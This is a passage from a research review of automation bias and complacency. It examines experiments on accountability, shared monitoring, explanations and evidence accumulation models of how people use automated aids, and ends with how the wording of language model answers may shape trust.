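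Being held to account is different because it involves other people. The pharmacist expects to explain her decisions to someone who can praise or blame her, so she should take more care over whatever that person will ask about. She may also favour the answer that is easiest to defend, which could be the software's. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, similarly distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a readiness to explain oneself.

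### Answering for accuracy, speed or steering

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using simulated flights with an imperfect aid. They made some students answerable for overall performance and others for one part of it, such as decision accuracy, speed or steering. Students answerable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors than students answerable for nothing. Being answerable for speed or steering did not help. Kupfer and colleagues, who review the experiment in *Check the box!*, add that students who felt answerable for the quality of their decisions checked the aid's recommendations more.

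This pattern suggests that people put more effort into whatever they expect to have to explain. If accountability had worked by making the students feel more responsible for the flight as a whole, it should also have helped those who answered for their steering. But a feeling of responsibility could be specific to one task, so the result favours the effort explanation without ruling out responsibility.

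Accountability reduced both omission and commission errors, whereas Skitka's bias training had a clear effect only on commission errors. Students who expect to be questioned about their accuracy have a reason to keep checking the gauges even when the aid gives no alert.

Professional pilots did not respond in the same way when Mosier and colleagues made them accountable, though pilots who already felt accountable checked more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students who felt accountable for how they used the automation also checked more and made fewer errors. The experimenters did not assign the feeling of accountability in either case, so neither result shows that it caused the difference.

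A more recent experiment did assign accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable. Accountable students may have relied less on bad advice, but the experiment compared total errors, so accountability could also have removed the difference by increasing errors among students with the better aid.

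When Wilkins searched for work on accountability and automation, he found only these two kinds of experiment, one by Skitka's group and one by Shah and Bliss. He objected that a researcher had been present as an authority figure, since people at work seldom have one beside them. In his own experiment, 40 people played a simulation, sharing resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data.

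The two groups differed in how much they shared and in both partners' scores, but not in how much work they said the task took. So expecting an interview may change behaviour even with no authority in the room. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interview, because one group also believed that nobody was recording anything. Participants also weren't given any wrong advice to resist.

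Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. People who do know can agree with their audience instead of thinking the decision through. A manager who has just bought an expensive system and praises it may therefore make staff more likely to follow its advice by asking them to justify their decisions.

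### Telling people that the decision is theirs

The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues compared an instruction about responsibility with a warning about errors. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated how suitable each one was. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

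The front page showed the ratings, but people could see the errors only if they opened the applicants' profiles. The software logged time, clicks and pages, so the researchers could see who had checked the profiles.

One group read only how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. The last group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. It also read that participants had to verify the ratings, were responsible for the choice, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

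| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed profile pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

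People who read that they were responsible said afterwards that this had made them check, but the log contains little evidence that they did. On the first job they opened about two more detailed pages than the basic group, with a 95% range from four fewer to eight more. That range is compatible with no effect or with almost twice as much checking, so the experiment is a poor basis for concluding that responsibility doesn't matter.

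The warning about errors led participants to check more, most clearly in the detailed pages on the first job and in the use of a chatbot transcript on the second. But the effect was less consistent than Kupfer and colleagues suggest when they describe a tendency towards more checking on every measure at every level of the dashboard. On the first job, the warned group spent an average of 121 seconds on the applicants' overview pages, against 234 seconds for the basic group.

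Neither instruction improved the choices, but there was little room for improvement because every group judged more than four out of five applicants correctly. Across all participants, those who opened more profile pages chose better (correlations of 0.34 to 0.49). Yet the warned group opened the largest number of detailed pages and did no better than the others. Perhaps careful people both open more pages and judge applicants better, so making someone open more pages would not necessarily improve their judgement.

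Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of responsibility. The first is that participants in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the basic group may have felt responsible already. This is plausible, and Skitka's group had the same difficulty. The second is that people do better when they answer for how they decide than when they answer for the result. That fits poorly here, because the responsible group expected questions about their reasoning. It also didn't hold in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, where those who answered for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those who answered for their method.

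The instruction also told people three things at once: that they owned the decision, that they had to check, and that they would be asked about their reasoning. If it had worked, it would have been unclear which part was responsible.

### Sharing the watch with another person

Experiments in which people monitor in pairs test loafing more directly. Safety-critical organisations add a second person in case the first fails, just as engineers often add backup components. But Skitka's pairs caught no more of the aid's failures than single students did, and she had no record of what each member had checked.

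In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues counted how often each person checked an automated process. People who believed a crewmate was also monitoring it checked less often than people working alone and were more likely to miss a failure. Because those working alone checked nearly everything, the researchers couldn't tell whether a pair would still do better than one person.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), made that comparison with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants worked out chemical orders, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated controller. To check each of its diagnoses, they had to click on two readings. Half worked alone. The others met a partner, sat beside them with a divider in between, and learned that only the team's monitoring would count. The controller never made a mistake, so the outcome was how many of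 its 144 diagnoses people checked fully.

People working alone checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. The two members of a pair together covered 125 on average, counting everything that at least one of them checked. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing cancelled the benefit of the second person, because 125 was not significantly more than 112. That conclusion is too strong for a study with only nine pairs. If partners had each checked as often as someone working alone, and independently, they would together have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half of the expected gain, though the data can't rule out that it removed all of it.

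On the questionnaire, people working with a partner agreed less that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, which was accurate, since they shared it. But they reported feeling about as motivated, and about as accountable for doing well, as people working alone, even though they did less. This is what we would expect from loafing, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check less because they feel less responsible.

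Cymek then changed whether anyone would know what each person had done. In two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), some people worked alone, some in pairs whose joint performance would count, and some in pairs but expecting individual feedback. Those in pairs without individual feedback checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, so the pair found more failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes the same three conditions, with a similar but less complete recovery.

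The best evidence in this group of studies comes from comparing pairs who expected feedback with pairs who did not, because the partner, the task and the evidence stayed the same. The comparison shows that people in pairs can check more but usually choose not to, so tired attention can't be the main reason for the difference. Expecting feedback was enough to make people check more, even though the feedback had no stated consequences.

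In these experiments, however, each person monitored a machine with a human colleague. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people loaf when the colleague is a machine. Some participants inspected circuit boards alone, and others inspected boards that a fairly reliable robot had already checked. According to Gizmodo, the second group spotted fewer defects.

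That could be loafing, or it could be a sensible estimate that a second search is worth less effort because it is less likely to find anything after a good inspector has checked the board. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier experiments found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can make people work harder. Both the loafing explanation and the effort account predict this.

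### How much of the outcome is the person's

Feeling less responsible next to a very good aid may simply be accurate. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to calculate how much of an outcome a person causes, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a person who chooses an action after seeing an aid's verdict, it is:

causal responsibility = H(action given the verdict) / H(action)

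H(action) is an observer's uncertainty about the person's choice before learning the aid's verdict, and H(action given the verdict) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's responsibility is 0 if they always do what the aid recommends, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if their choices have no connection to the verdict.

Suppose an inspector accepts half of all parts and rejects half, and so does her aid. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of one bit. If she agrees with the aid 90% of the time, whichever verdict it gives, the remaining uncertainty is:

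−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

Her responsibility is therefore 0.47 / 1, or 47%. If she agrees 99% of the time, it falls to about 8%.

This measures only a person's influence on the outcome. An inspector who examines every part and finds that the aid is nearly always right gets the same 8% as one who examines nothing and overrides the aid at random once in a hundred parts. Someone who ignores the aid and tosses a coin counts as fully responsible. The measure shows how little a conscientious person may add to a very accurate aid, but not whether a person has done their duty.

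Douer and Meyer also studied pairs of participants in which one made decisions with an automated system and the other watched. Users and observers gave similar estimates of how much the user contributed, but they explained bad outcomes differently. Users attributed them more to the system than to their own limits, while observers took too little account of how capable the system was.

Accountability carries a risk when managers overestimate how much a person could have improved on a good system's advice. They may blame staff for errors made by rightly trusting the system, and staff who expect such blame have a reason to override it more often than they should. An experiment that tests only wrong advice would count these extra overrides as an improvement.

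### Explanations and shifted responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that explaining an AI's advice can make people hand over responsibility. Two hundred online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The AI was set up to be wrong half the time, and participants got no feedback.

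On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once (0.995 times) and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. After the 12 cars, they rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues fitted a model with several paths between these answers. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and gave it more responsibility. Greater trust and greater responsibility were both associated with abandoning more correct answers. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer. In the model, the paths through trust and responsibility raised abandonment by 0.21 and 0.22 standard deviations, and the direct path lowered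 it by 0.26, for a net increase of 0.17.

The experiment controlled only whether people saw explanations, and seeing them had small effects. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations abandoned about 0.3 more correct answers out of 12 and rated the AI's responsibility about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. If explanations had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven and one time in six, respectively. Most of the argument depends on links between people's answers, which the experiment did not control.

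Measuring a mediator, the factor through which an effect is thought to occur, gives weaker evidence than manipulating it. Random assignment makes groups alike in everything except what the researchers changed, but participants chose their own ratings of the AI's responsibility, so those who gave high and low ratings may have differed in other ways. Someone who knows little about cars, for example, may both accept more advice and say that the AI did most of the work. As in Skitka's first experiment, participants also gave their ratings after they had finished, so following the advice may have caused the ratings. In one item, they rated whether the outcome was the "responsibility (contribution)" of the AI, and a person who had changed several answers to match the AI could truthfully agree.

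Matschak and colleagues tested two alternative models, but these changed only how trust and responsibility were related. A better test would assign responsibility directly, telling some participants that the company running the AI is responsible for the final price and others that they are responsible for it themselves. If the second group abandoned fewer correct answers, with everything else the same, existing differences in how responsible participants felt could not explain the effect.

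### Workers who answer for real decisions

In child welfare, people do answer for the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A computer tool gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers identified the wrong scores by calculating what the tool should have shown.

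The workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Getting approval takes effort, so on a simple version of the effort account they should have accepted more of the wrong scores.

Unlike the students in most experiments, these workers knew the job and could check the score against what the caller had said and the county's own records. Any of these advantages might explain their resistance as well as their duties do. Nobody assigned some workers to be responsible and others not, and the fault was an accident. The study is good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable at work, but weak evidence about why these workers resisted it.

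### Responsibility or effort

The experiments favour the view that accountability works mainly by making a check worth the effort. People in Cymek's experiment checked more when they expected individual feedback, and Skitka's students improved when they had to answer for accuracy, but not when they had to answer for speed. Both changes make being caught in a mistake worse. The warning in the hiring experiment also made checking more worthwhile, by raising the chance that a check would find something.

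There is little evidence that feeling responsible has any further effect. In the hiring experiment, people who said they felt more responsible barely checked more, and in the chemical plant experiment, people checked less while feeling just as liable. These results are not conclusive, because the samples were small and a single question is a crude measure of a feeling. But both suggest that the feeling has little effect on checking, and the main evidence against this consists of correlations, including those between errors and a sense of having handed over responsibility among Skitka's student participants.

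An experiment could separate the effort explanation from the responsibility explanation by paying some people for accuracy and others a flat rate, then telling some people in each group that the decision is theirs and others that it is the aid operator's. If the effort explanation is right, being told the decision is theirs should make little difference among people with the same money at stake and the same chance of being found out. If it still reduced errors, people would be responding to whose decision it was.

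## Models that combine several mechanisms

Many of the experiments so far are consistent with two or three explanations, perhaps because people follow wrong advice for several reasons at once. Someone might skip a check because it is tedious, take in less of what they do check, and trust the aid a little more each time nothing goes wrong. Some researchers have drawn diagrams of how such mechanisms reinforce each other, and others have fitted equations to people's choices and response times.

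### A habit that grows while nothing goes wrong

The best-known diagram is in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Parasuraman and Manzey start from complacency potential, their term for a person's tendency to pay less attention when working with a particular system. This tendency is stronger when the system is reliable, behaves consistently and does more of the job. It also depends on the person's attitudes to technology and experience with the system.

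This inclination doesn't always affect behaviour. An operator whose only task is to watch a pump controller will probably keep watching it, however much she trusts it. If she also has to answer phones and log deliveries, her attention will move to those tasks, especially if she is tired. She then looks at fewer of the pump's readings, or looks at them without taking them in.

This shift of attention causes no errors while the controller works. But if the controller gives no warning of a fault, she misses the fault, and if it gives a wrong diagnosis, she acts on it. In this model, the same shift can therefore produce both omission and commission errors.

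Error-free use then strengthens the habit. Suppose the automated diagnosis is wrong once in 100 times, and the controller checks only half the diagnoses but always catches an error when she checks. Her chance of acting on a wrong diagnosis is 0.5% each time, so she has about a 78% chance of getting through the next 50 without a mistake. She will also have skipped 25 checks, and may reasonably conclude that she didn't need them. But if she notices a failure, she trusts the system less and becomes more watchful.

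The model predicts that a reliable aid does the most harm to busy people. Neither the attention account nor the authority account predicts this alone, because limited attention doesn't explain why the aid's track record should matter, and deference to machines doesn't explain why having other tasks should matter.

The 1993 experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which only people with other tasks over-relied on the automation, partly support this. Dzindolet and colleagues add that the extent of over-reliance depended on how consistent the automation was. People over-relied on a system that was right 87.5% of the time throughout, and on one that was right 56.25% of the time throughout, but not on one that switched between the two levels every ten minutes. (Another summary of the same work, by Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, has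 over-reliance at its worst when reliability was high and constant.)

Over-reliance on a system that is wrong nearly half the time is hard to explain with the model, because so many failures should have made people watchful. Parasuraman and Manzey could reply that people who are too busy to notice a failure don't learn from it. That is plausible, but it makes this part of the model hard to test unless the experimenter points out each failure.

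The Berlin experiments also give the model mixed support. One early failure seemed to make students check more, as the model predicts, but a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more careless.

Two studies cited by Merritt and colleagues give better evidence that the problem is attention and not just where people look. Researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, but participants still failed to monitor it properly.

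The model doesn't treat authority or responsibility as separate factors. In this model, trust in machines can raise complacency potential, but it leads to errors only by drawing attention away from the evidence, which makes discounting hard to explain. The model also doesn't explain why people in pairs checked more when they expected individual feedback, unless feedback counts as another influence on motivation. It offers little explanation of anchoring, which doesn't require inattention.

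### Measuring the inclination

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire on complacency potential in 1993. Four readers had cut 100 statements to 16, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller."

Merritt and colleagues argue that the statements in the older complacency questionnaire mostly measure trust, whereas researchers now define complacency as a failure to monitor. They wrote ten new statements and gave them to 475 online participants along with 12 of the old ones. The answers to the new statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten a workload and the other about monitoring the automation. Answers to the workload statements correlated moderately with the old questionnaire, but answers to the monitoring statements did not.

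The interpretation of a study depends on which scale it uses. If people who score high on the 1993 questionnaire make more errors, that is evidence for the authority account, because the questionnaire is largely about how good machines are. A link between errors and poor scores on the monitoring scale is more relevant to attention.

Participants also read about busy situations and said how often they would check an automated system. Only the monitoring scale predicted their answers. People who favoured monitoring more showed less complacency in these hypothetical situations, with a correlation of −0.42. But asking people whether they believe in monitoring and then whether they would monitor is close to asking the same question twice. Merritt and colleagues recommend observing behaviour, for example with eye tracking. This seems essential because the professional pilots' actions were so far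 from the rule they endorsed.

### Combining beliefs, shortcuts and motivation

Dzindolet and colleagues' 2001 framework includes much of what the 2010 attention model leaves out. It combines a cognitive explanation (people use the aid's answer as a shortcut), a social one (they compare the aid with themselves) and a motivational one (Shepperd's theory of effort). The social part also includes a wish to stay in control, which can lead people to rely on themselves even when the aid is just as good. The framework therefore covers people who ignore good advice, which the attention model was not built to explain.

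If people compare an aid with themselves, making it more reliable should not make them rely on it more until it seems better than they are. Dzindolet and colleagues use this prediction to explain why some experiments found more reliance on better aids and others did not. The explanation is sensible, but testing it again requires measuring how good people think the aid is and how good they think they are.

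The framework explains less about how reliance changes with experience. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* describes Gao and Lee's extended decision field theory, which explains how people estimate their own and the automation's capabilities and how those estimates affect reliance. But in experiments by Lee and Moray, people running a simulated orange juice plant rarely changed which parts they controlled by hand, even after the automation failed, either because their estimates hardly changed or because switching was too much trouble.

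Mosier, who had proposed the shortcut explanation with Skitka, later wrote a chapter with Manzey, *Humans and Automated Decision Aids* (2019). The shortcut and inattention explanations fit together well. A person could treat the aid's answer as good enough, stop attending to the evidence as a result, and so make an error. If so, whether the error came from a shortcut or from inattention may be the wrong question, though it still matters whether the person could have attended if they had tried.

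### Wrong advice and missing advice

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias share a cause, but a shared cause would not necessarily make them equally harmful. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control task. Two groups had an aid that was always right until its first failure, when it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other no diagnosis. A control group never had an aid.

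Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one. Wickens and colleagues had given both groups the same run of correct advice, so different expectations of failure can't explain this difference, though they might explain the differences in earlier comparisons.

This is good evidence that the two failures have different consequences, but weak evidence that they have different causes, because one habit could produce both. A person who has stopped examining the readings will adopt a wrong diagnosis if the aid gives one. If the aid gives none, the same person must start diagnosing, perhaps slowly. The missing advice was also presumably easy to notice, because the aid had always given a diagnosis before. Skitka's students had no such clue when a gauge entered its red zone and the aid did not alert them.

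In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens also describes a broader pattern in which the more of a job automation does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The Berlin experiment with three versions of the aid did not support this pattern, but it was too small to be strong evidence against it.

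### A race between two answers

Diagrams like these show what influences what, but not by how much. Evidence accumulation models are more precise. They assume that a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one has enough, and they predict which answer the person gives and how long it takes.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, explain one built for air traffic control. Participants see a pair of aircraft and decide whether they will come too close to each other (a "conflict"). In some blocks they work alone, and in others an aid recommends an answer. The model gives each answer its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach its threshold wins. The time an answer takes is:

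time = (b − a) / d + t₀

Here b is the threshold, the amount of evidence the person demands, and a is the starting amount, which varies randomly between 0 and A. Evidence builds up at rate d, which varies from trial to trial around an average, v. The last term, t₀, is the time needed to take in the display and press a key.

Advice changes the average rates in two ways:

rate towards the advised answer = rate when working alone + E

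rate towards the other answer = rate when working alone − I

E (excitation) is how much the advice itself counts as evidence, and I (inhibition) is how much the advice suppresses evidence for the other answer. A person with a high E partly lets the aid answer, while a person with a high I still relies on the aircraft's positions and speeds but is slower to conclude that the aid is wrong.

It may not be possible to tell from accuracy alone which of these is happening. Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, and a person working alone gathers evidence for "conflict" at an average rate of 3 units a second and for "no conflict" at 2. Both totals start at zero and must reach 3 units, and the rates vary with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens if either E or I is 0.6 and the other is zero.

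| | Rate for "conflict" | Rate for "no conflict" | Chance of answering correctly | Time to reach "conflict" at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 3.0 | 2.0 | 76% | 1.00 s |
| Aid right, excitation | 3.6 | 2.0 | 87% | 0.83 s |
| Aid right, inhibition | 3.0 | 1.4 | 87% | 1.00 s |
| Aid wrong, excitation | 3.0 | 2.6 | 61% | 1.00 s |
| Aid wrong, inhibition | 2.4 | 2.0 | 61% | 1.25 s |

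Excitation and inhibition give the same accuracy here because both change the gap between the rates by 0.6. But excitation speeds up answers that agree with the aid, while inhibition slows down answers that go against it. Researchers fit the model by finding the values of E and I that best reproduce the accuracy and the whole spread of response times at the same time.

Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a model that combines several mechanisms to study when people treat an aid as an adviser and when they let it trigger their answer. People who correctly rejected wrong advice were slower than people who did matching problems without an aid, as inhibition predicts. When the aid was right 75% of the time, the model fits mainly supported inhibition. When it was right 95% of the time, people also accumulated evidence directly from its advice, and those who did so more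 also said they trusted it more.

Strickland and colleagues report that, across their studies, people mostly rely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to show excitation when it is better. This pattern resembles the comparison people make between the aid and themselves in Dzindolet's framework. It is also more sensible than blind deference, since evidence from a better source should count for more.

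### What one fit shows

The 2026 paper uses data from an earlier experiment by Boag, Strickland and others. Participants judged aircraft conflicts with and without an aid, and in some blocks they also had to remember to press a different key for aircraft with certain call signs. Strickland and colleagues fitted the full model and a version with E and I set to zero. The simpler version did far worse, by 3,478 and 3,187 points on two measures that penalise complexity.

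The model with E and I at zero is easy to beat, because nothing in it depends on what the aid recommends on a given trial, so it has to predict the same behaviour after right and wrong advice. Beating it shows that advice matters, but not that it works through these two mechanisms. A stricter test would be a comparison with a model in which the advised answer starts with some evidence in its favour, which is a natural way to express anchoring. If evidence fluctuates from moment to moment, this starting advantage mostly affects quick answers, because later evidence outweighs it, while a change in the rate at which evidence accumulates affects slow answers too.

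The comparison also removed excitation and inhibition together, so the evidence for each comes from its estimated size. Strickland and colleagues report Bayes factors, which here measure how strongly the data favour a value other than zero. For inhibition, the factor was 547 to 1 in blocks with the memory task but almost exactly even in blocks without it. For excitation, the data favoured zero by about 2 to 1 without the memory task and 4 to 1 with it.

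They suggest that people sensibly avoided excitation when they had call signs to remember, because a quick answer about the conflict could pre-empt the memory response. There was good evidence that excitation was lower in those blocks (about 15 to 1). But the estimate of excitation in those blocks was slightly negative, which would mean that advice slowed the answer it recommended. This makes no sense in the theory, though the negative estimate may be noise.

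People also had lower thresholds in blocks with the aid, meaning they demanded less evidence before answering. This could be a way of saving effort, but it could also be reasonable, because someone who expects good advice needs less evidence of their own.

None of the five explanations corresponds neatly to one parameter. Inattention should shrink the gap between the rates for the right and wrong answers, since Strickland and colleagues treat that gap as a measure of how well people process the task. Authority would probably appear as excitation. Feeling less responsible and wanting to finish sooner could both lower the thresholds, so fitting the model can't separate the responsibility explanation from the effort explanation.

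*A race to belief* (2025) fits a related model to university students' choices between AI and human informants, and compares the model's estimates with the trust the students reported. The model has a single running total, so evidence for one option counts against the other. Because the students chose whom to consult, the experiment is more relevant to the authority account than to whether people notice wrong advice.

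### Whether to use advice, and how much

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose a two-stage model in which people first decide whether to use the advice at all (activation), then how far to move their own answer towards it (integration). Fu and Hanaki summarise the study as showing that people more readily use advice labelled as an AI's, but this held for only three of the study's four main tasks.

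Vodrahalli and colleagues asked participants to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment or a person's income bracket. Participants marked their confidence on a slider, saw advice labelled as a human's or an AI's, and answered again. The advice was the same under both labels, and everyone read that it was 80% accurate. The researchers counted a person as activated if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its length.

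| Task | Moved after human advice | Moved after AI advice | Source that people expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Human |

This experiment comes close to testing whether people favour a machine beyond its assumed accuracy, because both sources had the same stated record. People still favoured whichever source they thought suited the task. That fits the narrower version of the authority account, in which people defer to whichever source seems most expert.

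Vodrahalli and colleagues then fitted two regressions. The first predicted whether people moved. A one-standard-deviation increase in belief in the source raised the log-odds of moving by 0.24, which would take someone from a 47% chance to about 53%. With belief held constant, the AI label had no clear effect. The second regression predicted how far people moved, and belief had almost no effect (0.001).

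The second result is the best argument for two stages, because if people simply gave more weight to sources they believed in, stronger belief should also have produced bigger moves. Even so, activation is inferred from how people move a slider, so someone who considers the advice carefully and rejects it looks the same as someone who ignores it.

The main finding also depended on how accurate the advice was said to be. In the painting task, the effect of belief was 0.223 when the advice was described as 80% accurate. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the task with stated accuracies of 65% and 95%, the effect was −0.003 and −0.222. Even if a stated accuracy of 95% leaves little room for prior opinions, that would predict no effect rather than a reversed one.

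The model needs a first answer from each person, and asking for one changes how people use advice. Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, tried to avoid this by estimating how a person would have answered alone. In its simplest form, the idea is:

chance of giving the AI's answer = r + (1 − r) × chance of reaching it alone

where r is the chance that the person relies on the AI. If someone would have reached the AI's answer 30% of the time alone and gives it 65% of the time with the AI, r is (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.5. In their model, reliance can also change with how confident the person and the AI are. They report that its estimates closely matched what people did in a second experiment, where participants answered before seeing the AI.

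A person who copies half the answers to save time and one who defers on half because the AI seems more competent both have an r of 0.5, so researchers can't tell from r why a person relied on the AI.

### Results that could refute the models

A model with enough mechanisms can fit any result, and parts of Dzindolet and colleagues' framework have this problem. They argue that people work harder and rely less on the aid when more is at stake, so soldiers in combat may ignore good aids. But they also predict that larger rewards would have made students ignore good aids less. Difficulty is just as ambiguous, because a hard task can make the aid look better than oneself but can also make one's own effort feel indispensable. The framework doesn't specify how strong these opposing effects are, so it can fit a result in either direction.

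Diagrams are still useful if researchers are clear about which links they have tested. In its theory of automation use, MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) draws solid arrows for links that experiments support and dotted arrows for links they have not confirmed. Researchers also need to define complacency carefully. Merritt and colleagues note that if researchers infer complacency only after someone makes an error, they can't use it to explain that error. Researchers can avoid this circularity by comparing how often people check with how often they should.

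*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes an earlier computer model that reproduces the basic loss of monitoring, the effects of varying reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator. This is weaker support for the model than it sounds, because anyone who builds a model after reading the experiments knows which results it has to produce.

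The accumulation models are less flexible than their number of parameters suggests. Strickland and colleagues use 17 rate parameters to cover 80 combinations of conditions and answers. Within each type of block, a single E and a single I have to account for choices and response times both when the aid is right and when it is wrong. The data could therefore contradict the model. If people often noticed wrong advice and discarded it, an E estimated from trials where the advice was right would predict too many errors on trials where it was wrong.

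Strickland and colleagues generally recommend constraining effects such as excitation (E) and inhibition (I) to be positive, because negative values make no psychological sense. This helps when data are scarce, but it also rules out the negative excitation that would count against the theory. It therefore seems better to publish the unconstrained fit as well, as they did.

Two models can also fit the same data equally well. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of accumulation models of behaviour in traffic, describes a study in which confidence ratings distinguished two models that choices and response times could not. The review adds that several conclusions in that field each rest on a single publication. Recording people's confidence, or what they looked at, would allow stricter tests of models of how people use automated aids.

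Some predictions are specific enough to test now. The 2010 model would be weakened if busy operators kept checking just as much over months of error-free use. Dzindolet's framework would be weakened if people who rated an aid below themselves relied on it as heavily as people who rated it above. The two-stage model would be weakened if belief in a source changed how far people move toward its advice as well as whether they move.

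The hardest test of the accumulation models would be to fit E and I to one group of people, predict the choices and response times of a new group using the same aid, and compare those predictions with those of a model that gives the advice only a head start.

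## Experiments on the wording of language model answers

The aids in the accumulation models gave only a verdict, such as "conflict". A language model gives its verdict in sentences, and their wording may influence people as much as the verdict does.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it wrongly answers yes in a short, well-written paragraph. On the attention account, the person doesn't notice the error. A misspelling or a contradiction might prompt a second look, but the paragraph has neither, and the evidence against it is on a web page the person hasn't opened. On the effort account, the reasons in the paragraph make a further check seem unnecessary. On the authority account, people take confident wording as a sign of competence. If anchoring is the cause, the "yes" will pull people's judgments towards it however the chatbot words the rest.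 The responsibility account is the least specific about wording, though a phrase like "ask your pharmacist" could remind people that the decision is theirs.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also argue that people can mistake polished answers for reliable ones. Language models state invented facts as fluently, and often as confidently, as true ones, and they can imitate experts by adding citations and structure. The argument is plausible, but it draws on other people's research, and testing it requires experiments that change the wording while keeping the answer the same.

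An experiment could add "I'm not sure, but" to the chatbot's answer. If confidence works through authority, the phrase should lower people's opinion of the chatbot and make them warier of its other answers too. The effort explanation predicts that people will take more care with that answer because an error seems more likely, and the attention explanation predicts the same because the phrase catches the eye. The anchoring explanation predicts that the phrase will have little effect.

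### Easy reading and truth

Processing fluency is how easy a text is to read and understand. Psychologists suspect that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true after encountering them repeatedly, perhaps because a familiar sentence is easier to process. Reber and Schwarz tested ease more directly in 1999 by showing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to see against a white background. People judged the easily visible statements true slightly more often than chance, and the less visible ones true at about the chance rate.

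These were judgements about trivia, where people had little other information, and the colour effect was small. People can also learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood, as Unkelbach showed in 2007 by training them on statements where the easily processed ones were mostly false. Someone who has often caught a chatbot making well-written mistakes might similarly learn to distrust well-written answers.

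Difficult reading does not reliably make people think harder. In a 2007 experiment by Alter and others, people made fewer careless mistakes on trick questions when the font was hard to read. In 2015, Meyer and others pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

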